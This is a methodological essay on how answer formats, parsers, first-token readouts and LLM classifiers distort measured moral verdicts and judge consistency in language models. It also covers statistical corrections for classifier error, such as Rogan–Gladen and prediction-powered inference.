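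*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes survey research on how answer formats affect responses. McClendon warns that forced-choice formats "may substitute one type of response effect for another", so removing the midpoint doesn't guarantee a more truthful answer. According to Schwarz and colleagues, printed lists favour early options, while lists read aloud favour later ones. Mackinnon and Wang, however, argue that the advantage of early options has little practical effect in self-report questionnaires.

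A person may choose the midpoint out of boredom or to avoid an argument, while a model may choose it because its developers trained it not to take sides. In both cases, a leaning can go unrecorded when a neutral answer is available, and forcing a choice can make the respondent appear to have a leaning when there is none.

Researchers also disagree about how forcing a choice affects models on average. Among the studies that Didenko and colleagues review, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers looked increasingly random once they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural differences when they removed the fixed list of options, while Moore and colleagues found answers fairly consistent with and without one. These results can all be right for different questions. If a model has no clear preference and chooses by position,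 balancing the order makes its answers nearly random. If it leans slightly toward one option, forcing a choice exaggerates that leaning, as in the 6% and 4% that became 60% and 40%.

### Which neutral answers to offer

Forced pairs remain useful for ranking models. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options, and the order of the models remained stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Forced pairs may therefore support a claim that one model chooses tradition more often than another, but showing that a model prefers tradition requires letting it answer that it has no preference.

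A single neutral option can merge replies that mean different things, so it helps to list them separately.

| What the model would say freely | Option that records it |
|---|---|
| The two sides are equally good or equally at fault | No preference, or equal blame |
| The account leaves out something important | Not enough information |
| It should not judge this | Decline to judge |
| One side is slightly better | Slightly prefer A, slightly prefer B |

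The researcher can then run the same cases with and without these options, in both orders. Where the model chose "no preference", its forced answers show what broke the tie. If they follow the printed order, the model chose by position. If they favour the same side across orders, labels and wordings, the model has either a slight leaning or a consistent rule for breaking ties. Changing the cases can help to tell these apart, since a model with a slight leaning should switch when the other side becomes a little better, as GPT-4o did when it stopped choosing the car after the money rose to $10,000.

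Every forced-choice result should be reported with the share of neutral answers. Without that share, a reader who sees that a model chose X in 60% of forced answers can't tell whether it took a side in nearly every run when it could answer neutrally, or in only one run out of ten.

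## Reading a verdict from free text

When a model answers in its own words, the recorded verdict depends on the method used to read the reply. These invented replies to the tea post show how pattern matching, first-token probabilities, human readers and classifiers can each give the wrong verdict on a reply that another method would get right.

| Readout | Reads correctly | Misreads | Recorded by mistake |
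|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: first label in the text | "NAH. You were both being considerate." | "I wouldn't say YTA. Nobody did anything wrong." | Narrator at fault |
| First token: likeliest label at the start | "NAH, since you only asked a question." | "Your worry makes sense, and so does her reaction. NAH." | Whichever label was the least unlikely opening |
| Human | "Checking was kind, but pressing her was patronizing." | "Next time, ask what support she wants." | No one at fault |
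| Classifier | "Neither of you owes an apology." | "Next time, ask what support she wants." | Narrator at fault |

The advice in the last two rows should count as No Verdict. A human reader who expects a verdict may mistake the friendly tone for one. A classifier that receives the post along with the reply may judge the man instead of classifying the reply. Huang therefore defines his classifiers' task as transcribing a stated decision, not making a new moral judgment.

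### Answers that a parser misses

Pattern matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but the replies it fails to parse may not be a random sample. Huang's strict parser checked for "yes" or "no" at the start of each reply. It failed on 2,400 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, just over a third of the model's answers in the main yes/no comparison. In 2,399 of those replies, the model had answered clearly but in bold, with the full stop inside the bold markers.

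The parser read 77.7% of the replies when the question was about approving and "yes" came first, but only 43.6% when the question was about opposing and "no" came first. It also read fewer replies on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. When Huang added a more lenient parser, the model's flip contrast shrank from −0.18 to −0.13, so the unread replies had made its bias look about 40% larger.

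A similar problem occurred when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer with a plus or minus sign. With reasoning off, the strict parser read 12.0% of its replies in one set of prompts, while a parser that ignored formatting characters read 97.5%. Counting the replies that the parser fails to read in each condition would expose such problems.

### Forcing a verdict from the first token

Reading a verdict from the first token's probabilities takes less compute than parsing a reply because the model doesn't have to generate the reply. The usual method compares the permitted labels only with one another and ignores whether the model was likely to write any of them. Constrained decoding does the same when the grammar requires a label at the start.

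Villuri and colleagues asked five small open-weight models which of two responses was better, showed each pair in both orders, and told the models to answer with exactly one character. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical comparisons, the three Qwen3 models still failed to begin with a verdict in at least one order on 12% to 49% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed on under 3%.

In the table, a flip means that the preferred response changed when the order changed. The last column uses the first token if it was a verdict and the judge's written-out answer if it wasn't.

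| Judge | Benchmark, labels | No opening verdict | Flip rate, first token forced | Flip rate, judge writes if needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, X/Y | 49.4% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, A/B | 33.9% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, 1/2 | 32.4% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench, X/Y | 33.7% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench, X/Y | 11.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
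| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench, X/Y | 2.9% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench, X/Y | 0.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar, X/Y | 0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of starting its reply with "Looking", a 6% chance of starting with X and a 1% chance of starting with Y. The forced read returns X, the label of the first response. If the researcher swaps the responses and the forced read returns X again, the recorded winner changes, even though the judge had not reached a decision in either order.

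With two labels and no ties, a flip occurs exactly when the same position wins both times. On the 924 pairs where a judge did not open with a verdict in both orders, the forced read flipped 89.7% of the time, and all but two of those flips came from choosing the first response twice. When the judges wrote out their answers to the same pairs, the flip rate was 47.5%, so the forced read overstated position bias on these pairs by 42 points.

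Going by the figures in the table, about three-quarters of these 924 pairs came from Qwen3-8B judging the same comparisons with three sets of labels, so they are less varied than pairs from 924 separate comparisons would be. Llama and Phi produced too few such pairs to test, so the evidence for the size of the effect comes from one model family.

Checking the judges' accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50%, and the written verdicts on these difficult pairs were also close to chance. The two readouts differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. Researchers who compare formats on moral dilemmas have no accuracy figure to check, and the forced read distorts what they want to measure.

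A model that opens with a verdict in one study may not do so in another. Qwen3-8B opened with a verdict on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. Villuri and colleagues also cite an earlier multiple-choice experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B opened with a valid answer only 9.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% in theirs.

Measuring the share of replies that would open with a verdict takes only one computation per prompt and no human labels. Generating text only for the remaining replies cut generation by 85.5%. Some errors remain, because judges sometimes reverse their opening label. Phi nearly always opened with a verdict but reversed it on 5.4% of the pairs checked, while Llama never did so in 300 pairs. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which Villuri and colleagues say leading commercial models do not provide.

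### When a classifier removes false instability

Using a classifier instead of a rigid method to read a model's answers can make them look much more stable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording, in whether they lettered or numbered the options, and in how they asked for the answer.

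Hua and colleagues first scored the answers by rule. For multiple-choice questions they compared the likelihoods of the options, for questions about stories they counted the words shared with the correct answer, and for mathematics they used software that recognizes equivalent expressions. They then showed Gemini 2.0 Flash the question and asked whether the model's reply matched the correct answer.

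On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the classifier, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. Some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so the choice was not at the start of the reply, the position that likelihood scoring might measure.

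The rigid readout also made some models look less capable. With the classifier, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2.

The next table shows how closely the models' rankings matched between templates, where 1 means an identical order. The last two columns come from human readers, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

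| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rules | Rank correlation, classifier | Kappa, humans and classifier | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 0.98 | 88% |

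Both correlations cover the same four open-weight models for the three multiple-choice benchmarks at the top. The classifier made no difference on MATH, where the rules could already recognize equivalent expressions. The improvement elsewhere therefore seems to come from recognizing equivalent answers, which a good enough parser can also do.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of evaluation. This is convincing for average accuracy but less so for individual answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, human readers judged Gemma-2 either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions, compared with 73% across the six benchmarks. These figures don't show how often correctness changes between any two templates, because 12 templates give an answer many chances to change. But the models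 always chose the most likely token, so sampling can explain little of the change.

The classifier's success also depends on having the correct answer in its prompt. If the reference is "50 years" and the model wrote "Fifty years", the word-overlap rule gives half credit, while the classifier only has to classify the two as equivalent, without working out the answer from the story. It also has only two possible outputs, so confusing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect the score.

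The tea post has no reference answer, so a classifier has to decide which of five categories, if any, a reply expresses. The results for NarrativeQA suggest that answers get harder to classify as they become less constrained. Its answers are short phrases about a story, and even with a reference answer for comparison, the human readers agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.69, about the same as their agreement with the classifier. They were told to mark ambiguous answers as wrong. That rule can work when a question has a correct answer, but a reply to the tea post may be deliberately ambiguous to avoid blaming either person.

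### Transcribing a stated decision

In Huang's free-text condition, two classifiers from different model families labeled each reply as choosing one of the two courses of action or as making no clear commitment. They agreed almost perfectly, even though they had no correct answer to compare the replies with.

The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, with a kappa of 0.985. They never assigned opposite decisions to any of the 22,471 replies in which both found a decision. Reversing the order of the options in the classifier's prompt changed none of the committed verdicts in 2,257 comparisons, and replacing the labels with neutral ones changed none in 1,123.

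But the models had been asked for a decision, and both classifiers recognized one in 97.5% of the replies. All 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course at all. Given the rounding in the 99.3%, both classifiers called at most about 250 replies noncommittal. They therefore disagreed about at least 39% of the replies that at least one of them called noncommittal.

In the human check, too, most disagreements were about whether a reply contained a decision. Huang read 120 cases, which he had chosen for their difficulty, without seeing the classifiers' labels. When he and a classifier both found a decision, he agreed with one classifier every time and with the other in all but one case. On whether there was a decision, his agreement with the two was only 87.9% and 78.3%. Because the cases were difficult and he was the only reader, these figures don't estimate the error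 rate on ordinary replies.

An open prompt omits the request that made this readout so reliable. If a fifth of the replies to the tea post offer only sympathy and advice, the question on which Huang's classifiers differed comes up in a fifth of the data instead of 1% or 2%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's human readers had trouble with the same question, whether to label a reply No one at fault or No Verdict. The 99.3% figure therefore can't be used to estimate classifier accuracy for open prompts.

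### Changing the classifier's prompt

A classifier is also a language model answering a prompt, so its verdicts can depend on how the researcher words that prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this with 25 judge models and 880 items that already had human labels. Each judge saw every item under two differently worded instructions. In one pair, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate", and both called for a yes or no answer. Each judge also answered the identical prompt more than once, to measure how much its verdicts varied when the wording stayed the same.

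| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judge whether a statement is true | Yes, no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the response people preferred | A, B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A, B | 3.4 points |

These losses are in addition to the judges' own noise. After accounting for how models from one company tend to share weaknesses, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than the 2-point threshold the researchers had set. Coherence still had the largest loss when they reduced its scale to two values, so the number of options doesn't fully explain that loss.

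A small loss does not always mean that a judge is reliable. The coherence results for four judges show why.

| Judge | Agreement, identical prompt | Agreement, reworded prompt | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash loses the least agreement when the wording changes, but its verdicts are also the least reproducible. It gave conflicting verdicts on a third of the summaries even when the wording stayed the same, so it had less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude judges with self-agreement below 90% from their main averages. Including them would lower the average loss for coherence to 15.8 points.

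The experiment depends on the two instructions meaning the same thing, which no independent reader has confirmed. If one wording of the coherence question implies a stricter standard, a judge that follows both wordings faithfully will look unstable.

Yagubyan found a similar effect in a much smaller test. He gave his two judges ten questions under two prompts and took the majority of 20 verdicts for each. The majority changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. However, the second prompt added step-by-step instructions as well as changing the wording, and some pairs were close enough for the majority to change by chance.

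Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to *Flaw or Artifact?*. They argue that anyone who replaces a rigid parser with a classifier must also measure how sensitive the classifier is. Huang's classifiers passed a test of this kind, but reporting a plainly stated decision is easier than rating coherence. Classifying an open reply about the tea post is probably between the two in difficulty, because the wording of the instructions can matter more when the advice is tactful.

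This matters most when a researcher compares a forced choice with an open prompt. Only the open replies go through the classifier, so any bias in its instructions appears as a difference between the formats. Classifying the same open replies under two or three versions of the instructions shows how much the result depends on them. The researcher can also remove the labels from the forced-choice explanations, classify those, and compare the results with the labels the model chose. This is a rough check on the classifier, because an explanation written to defend a label is probably easier to classify than an open reply.

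### Two classifiers can share a mistake

Researchers often run a second classifier and report how well the two agree. If each reply has one correct label, every disagreement means that at least one classifier is wrong, which sets a minimum for their errors:

average error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

The majority verdicts of Yagubyan's two judges differed on 7 of 29 tasks (24%), with a kappa of 0.51. If each task had one right answer, at least one judge was wrong on each of those 7, so their average error rate was at least 12%. It could be much higher, because judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other.

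Shared mistakes can come from the test itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, in which the correct response always came first in the two-way comparisons. Most judges gave the same verdicts across all wordings, and a judge that always answered "A" would have looked both stable and accurate. Shared instructions could also cause shared mistakes in moral classification. If both classifiers are instructed to treat sympathetic criticism as blame, both may label a gentle suggestion "Narrator at fault".

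Models can also share mistakes because they learned from similar data. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two votes, because their errors were correlated. Adding classifiers therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

To find the shared errors, people have to read some of the replies on which the classifiers agree. Suppose two classifiers agree on 950 of 1,000 replies. A researcher who sends only the 50 disputed replies to human readers is assuming that the other 950 verdicts are right. If the readers also check a random 100 of the agreed replies and find 5 wrong verdicts, the 950 probably contain about 48 errors.

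## Removing the structure and classifying the answers

In their last format change, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used an open prompt and assigned verdicts to the replies with a classifier. On the 100 unedited posts, 55.0% of these verdicts differed from the verdict-first ones, more than twice the rate for either structured change.

The mix of verdicts also changed. The share of "Narrator at fault" verdicts fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The share of "No Verdict" was 21.0%, compared with 0.2% in the explanation-first format and 2.0% with the instructions in the system message. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the open replies as mostly supportive validation and practical advice. They conclude that the models act as moral judges because the scaffold prompts them to, not by default.

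The flip rate was 47% for GPT-4.1, 51% for DeepSeek V3, 53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69% for Qwen2.5-72B. Claude had changed only 13% and 11% of its verdicts under the structured changes. Claude may judge differently when the prompt doesn't ask for a label, but a classifier that often misread its prose would produce the same increase.

### Everything that changed at once

The open prompt removed the whole scaffold in one step, and the classifier added a new readout.

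| Element | Verdict-first format | Open prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A tool for evaluating moral dilemmas | None |
| Source of the post | Named as "Am I the Asshole" | Not stated |
| Instruction to judge | Determine whether the poster is the asshole | None, apart from any question in the post |
| Labels | Five, with definitions | None |
| Explanation | One paragraph | No request and no length limit |
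| Readout | Parser extracts the label | Classifier reads the reply |
| Meaning of INFO | The post lacks details needed to judge it | The reply gives only advice or a summary |

Any of these differences could have changed the recorded verdicts. Without a length limit, for example, a model has room to express sympathy for both people before it criticizes either. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

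The classifier's instructions also add structure. For the original posts, they include five sample replies with the correct labels. They tell the classifier to choose "Other at fault" or "No one at fault" when a reply takes the narrator's side, and "Narrator at fault" when it criticizes only the narrator, even sympathetically. The classifier is given the reply but not the post. This keeps it from making its own judgment of the narrator, but it may miss criticism that makes sense only with the story. For example, "Next time, let her decide" is a mild reproach to a narrator who has just tried to decide for her, but without the post it can look like ordinary advice.

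Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the classifier different instructions for the posts rewritten in the neutral first person or the third person. These instructions include no sample replies and tell the classifier to prioritize judgments of actions over sympathy. Their category for unclear replies includes requests for more information, which the instructions for the original posts don't mention. The results for all 1,200 texts therefore combine classifications made under three sets of instructions.

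Agreement was 27.5 to 37.2 points lower with the open prompt than between structured formats, depending on the version of the posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this fairly stable gap as evidence that the open prompt has a large effect regardless of how the story is told. But a classifier that misread a constant share of replies would also produce a stable gap.

### The 35.7% in the abstract

According to the study's abstract, two structured formats agree on 67.6% of verdicts, and only 35.7% of cases get the same verdict in "all three protocols". The four models gave the same verdict in all three structured formats in 61% of cases on average, so the 35.7% figure seems to refer to a different set of protocols, although a reader would naturally assume it refers to those formats.

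The 35.7% evidently covers the three formats that van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared with verdict-first, including the open prompt. They report that 55.8% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 73.8% of Qwen's changed across these formats, the lowest and highest rates of the four models. The share of verdicts that matched therefore ranged from 26.2% to 44.2%, and 35.7% is near the middle of that range.

The 67.6% fits this reading too. Among the three alternatives, only explanation-first and the system version form a structured pair. Agreement averages 72.7% across all three structured pairs and, based on the study's flip counts, 75.2% across the two that include verdict-first. That leaves about 67.7% for explanation-first and the system version.

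The abstract's lowest agreement figure thus depends on the classifier. The relevant figure for how often verdicts stay the same when one structured format is replaced with another is 61%.

### The check on the classifier

The study is inconsistent about which model assigned the open-prompt verdicts. The notes to its tables of formats and flip rates name Gemini, while the methods section and the human check name GPT-4.1-mini. If Gemini assigned the verdicts, the published human check applies to a different classifier.

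Two people read a sample of replies in which van Nuenen and Sachdeva had deliberately included extra ambiguous ones. The appendix gives results for the 59 replies that remained after duplicates were removed.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and human 2 | 67.8% | 0.588 |
| Human 1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 47.5% | 0.356 |
| Human 2 and GPT-4.1-mini | 55.9% | 0.465 |

The methods section describes a sample of 100 replies with 66.1% agreement between the two people. Agreement on 100 replies would be a whole-number percentage, but 39 out of 59 is 66.1%, so the whole check seems to have used 59 replies.

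GPT-4.1-mini chose No Verdict for 40% of the 59 replies (about 24), while the two humans chose it for 15% and 19% (about 9 and 11). The model's additional No Verdicts, at least 13, account for at least two-fifths of its disagreements with each person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that GPT-4.1-mini treated hedged replies and advice as abstentions.

Agreement was much better on whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. The two people agreed on 88.7% of replies (kappa 0.76), and the classifier's kappa with them was between 0.79 and 0.90. But 88.7% can't be a share of 59 replies, and it does match 47 out of 53, so the researchers may have left out some of the replies with No Verdict. If so, these figures cover only replies in which the readers had found a judgment, and don't test whether the classifier can tell a judgment from advice.

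### How misreadings become flips

To describe how misreadings affect the flip rate, let f be the true rate, e the share of open replies that the classifier misreads, and a the recorded rate.

With two possible verdicts, the record shows a flip either when the verdict changed and the classifier read it correctly, or when the verdict stayed the same and the classifier misread it:

a = f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e

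f = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the true flip rate is 20% and the classifier misreads 10% of replies, the recorded rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A model that never changed its verdict would still have a recorded flip rate of 10%.

With five verdicts, a misreading of a changed verdict usually produces another wrong label, so the record still shows a flip. It hides the change only if the classifier happens to choose the original verdict. If misreadings are spread evenly over the four wrong labels, this happens in a quarter of them:

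a = f(1 − e/4) + (1 − f)e

f = (a − e) / (1 − 1.25e)

The table applies this formula to the recorded 55%.

| Share of replies misread | Implied true flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 48.3% | 17% |

The last row uses the classifier's average disagreement with the two humans. The estimate in that row is very sensitive to which human's labels are taken as correct. The true flip rate is 24% using human 2's labels and 7% using human 1's.

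The formula assumes that the parser reads every forced-choice label correctly, that the classifier is equally likely to misread changed and unchanged verdicts, and that the human labels are correct. The resulting "true" rate still includes sampling noise.

The least realistic assumption is that the errors are evenly spread, since the human check found that the classifier assigned No Verdict far too often. This kind of error can affect at most 21.0% of open replies, the share that the classifier labelled No Verdict. Even if all of those replies contained the model's original verdict, at least 55 − 21 = 34% of recorded verdicts would still have changed.

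The full sample gives almost the same figure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list 1,642 flips in 4,800 comparisons for the open prompt, or 34.2%. They sort all of these flips by whether the narrator's blame status changed, so the count seems to leave out moves to No Verdict. The true flip rate could then be below 34% only if the classifier also confused the four verdicts about blame with one another. This is possible, since many of the human readers' disagreements were over whether a reply blamed only the narrator or both parties.

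### Why 48% is probably too high

An audit that oversamples ambiguous replies will find a higher error rate than a random one. Suppose the classifier misreads 60% of ambiguous replies and 10% of clear ones. If a fifth of replies are ambiguous, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. In an audit where three-quarters of the replies are ambiguous, the error rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 47.5%. The study's 48% error rate is therefore compatible with an overall error rate of 20%, and so with a true flip rate near 47%.

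A researcher who knew how likely each kind of reply was to enter the audit could weight the results to recover the 20%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't give these probabilities. An audit of unusually easy replies would have the opposite problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that when errors concentrate on harder items, error rates from a convenience sample give the wrong correction.

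Part of the 48% also reflects the difficulty of the task. The two people disagreed with each other on 32% of the replies, so even a perfect classifier would have disagreed with at least one of them on those. The classifier disagreed with one person 12 percentage points more often than the two disagreed with each other, and with the other person 20 points more often.

### Correcting the share of a verdict

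A researcher can have people read a random sample of the replies, measure the classifier's errors on that sample, and correct the overall results. The appropriate method depends on whether the claim is about the flip rate or about how common a verdict is, such as how often the open replies blame the narrator.

For a share, a standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. It needs the classifier's sensitivity, which here is the share of narrator-blaming replies that it recognizes, and its specificity, the share of all other replies that it correctly leaves out:

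corrected share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier recognized 60% of the replies that blamed only the narrator and wrongly counted 2% of the other replies as doing so, the true rate behind the recorded 9.2% would be (0.092 − 0.02) / 0.58, or about 12%.

By the same formula, classifier error could explain the whole fall from 38.2% to 9.2% only if the classifier's sensitivity were 9.2 / 38.2, or 24%, assuming no false additions. It would then have missed about three in four replies that blamed the narrator, and more if there were any false additions. Excess use of No Verdict can't explain the whole fall alone. Even if every No Verdict reply had blamed the narrator, the share would be 9.2 + 21.0 = 30.2%, which is 8 points below the verdict-first figure.

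With more than two categories, the correction uses the full confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of reply. The invented example below has three categories.

| Verdict according to people | Recorded: blames narrator | Recorded: doesn't blame narrator | Recorded: No Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames narrator | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Doesn't blame narrator | 2% | 78% | 20% |
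| No Verdict | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose 15% of the replies blame the narrator, 70% don't, and 15% give no verdict. The classifier would record these shares as 11.9%, 57.6% and 30.5%. It recognizes 90% of the real No Verdict cases, but it roughly doubles their share because it also moves a fifth of the other replies, which make up 85% of the total, into that category. The researcher knows the recorded shares and the matrix, and can solve three equations for the three true shares. The first is 0.70 × blames + 0.02 × doesn't blame + 0 × No Verdict = 0.119.

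Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this kind of correction still works when the audit has a different mix of verdicts from the main data, as long as the classifier's error rates for each verdict are the same in both. A researcher can therefore add extra narrator-blaming replies to the audit to get enough of them. But adding extra ambiguous replies breaks the assumption, because the classifier makes more mistakes on them than on ordinary replies with the same verdict.

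The number of human labels limits the precision of a corrected rate. In one example, where the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 labels, even with unlimited classified replies. Having too few labels in one category can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three audited titles were missing from it, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

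*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction in a large project. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. Its sensitivity was estimated at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%, based on 164 pairs that people had also checked. The researchers used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates to get confidence intervals. None of the checked pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs. A Reddit study would make a similar assumption if it audited replies from only one model.

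### Correcting a flip rate

Correcting the overall shares doesn't correct the flip rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel in a share but not in individual cases. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These shifted the rate by only 4 points, which implies about 200 labelled items, so the judge misclassified about 12% of them. In a comparison of formats, each of those 24 errors could create a false flip.

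False flips are more common still when the classifier reads both sides of a comparison. Labour economists have the same problem when they study changes of occupation. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023) estimates that about 10% of occupation codes in survey data are wrong. Workers who stay in the same occupation are nearly twice as likely as that to appear to have moved, since either of their two codes may be wrong. In the Reddit comparison, the classifier's errors affect only one side because it reads only the open reply, but they would affect both sides if two open prompts were compared.

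The economists correct the moves separately for each pair of old and new occupations. A researcher could do something similar with verdicts by grouping the posts by forced-choice verdict and applying the confusion matrix to each group's open replies. The corrected share that kept the original verdict then gives the group's flip rate. This works if the classifier's errors depend only on the content of the open reply and each group is large enough.

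A simpler method treats the flip itself as the quantity to estimate. People read a random sample of the open replies, without seeing the classifier's label or the forced-choice verdict, and the researcher checks how often their verdicts differ from the forced choice:

corrected flip rate = classifier's rate on all replies + (human rate − classifier's rate on the audited replies)

Suppose the classifier records flips in 55% of 400 open replies. In a random sample of 100 of these replies, it records 56 flips, but human readers find 44. The corrected rate is 55 + (44 − 56) = 43%.

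This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a small set of reliable observations with many machine predictions. It requires no assumption about the kind of mistakes the classifier makes. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the target can be the average of any function of the data, so the method can estimate how often two verdicts differ.

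However, the classifier may add little precision. If the net difference of 12 in the example comes from 14 false flips and 2 missed ones, the corrected rate for the 400 replies has a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4.3 from the 100 human readings alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit for their own correction. Under their formula, a classifier that is equally accurate on both of two categories must be at least 85% accurate before it can beat human labels alone. None of the judges in their main test, on human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough.

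A random audit can still include more of the difficult replies if the researcher sets and records the probability of choosing each reply. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this method design-based supervised learning. If people read half of the replies that look ambiguous and a tenth of the others, each ambiguous reply counts for 2 and each of the others for 10. The weights remove the bias that affects the Reddit study's audit. Egami and colleagues also show that even highly accurate labels need the correction. In one of their simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

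All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which is doubtful when two people agree on only 68% of replies. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds an expert check. Two people label every audited reply, and an expert then labels a random selection in which replies they disagreed on are more likely to be included. The selection must also include some replies they agreed on, since both may have made the same mistake. In simulations, this method reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the first two readers' labels were informative.

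The expert's reading of a reply about the tea post is still an interpretation. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one that the chosen procedure for settling disagreements would produce. A published flip rate should therefore come with the rule the readers followed, such as whether "next time, let her decide" counts as blame.

### Classifying the forced-choice explanations

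Classifying the forced-choice explanations, with their labels removed, gives three recorded verdicts for each model and post: the label the model chose, the classifier's label for the explanation, and the classifier's label for the open reply.

Comparing the classifier's reading of each explanation with the label the model chose tests the classifier on text whose intended verdict is known. The models chose the label blaming the narrator 38.2% of the time. If the classifier found that blame in 36% of the explanations, it could evidently recognize blame when a model stated it. If it found blame in only 20%, much of the fall to 9.2% might come from the classifier.

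Comparing the explanation with the open reply applies the same classifier to both, so a constant tendency to choose No Verdict should affect both. The flip rate would still include errors from both classifications. Because the explanations are probably easier to classify, good results on them wouldn't prove that the classifier is accurate on open replies, though poor results would be a clear warning.

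Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could run this test without collecting new answers. They already remove labels from the start of explanations when they separately analyze how confident the wording is. They would also have to remove labels repeated later in the explanation, including phrases such as "not the asshole".

### The shift toward excusing the narrator

The open-prompt count includes 775 changes from a verdict that blames the narrator to one that doesn't, and 100 changes in the opposite direction. Ordinary misreadings can't easily produce such an imbalance. If about half of the 4,800 original verdicts blamed the narrator, as GPT-4.1's did by design, about 2,400 verdicts could have been misread as changing in each direction. Misreadings caused at most 100 changes toward blame, so if they were equally common in the other direction, they caused at most about 100 of the 775.

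Classifier error could account for the whole difference of 675 only if the classifier misread more than a quarter of the replies to posts where the forced choice had blamed the narrator, and made almost no mistakes in the opposite direction. Its instructions make some one-sided error plausible, because open replies often validate the narrator and the classifier may count that as siding with him. But GPT-4.1-mini agreed well with people on whether a reply blamed the narrator, which is evidence against an error this large if GPT-4.1-mini was the classifier used for these results.

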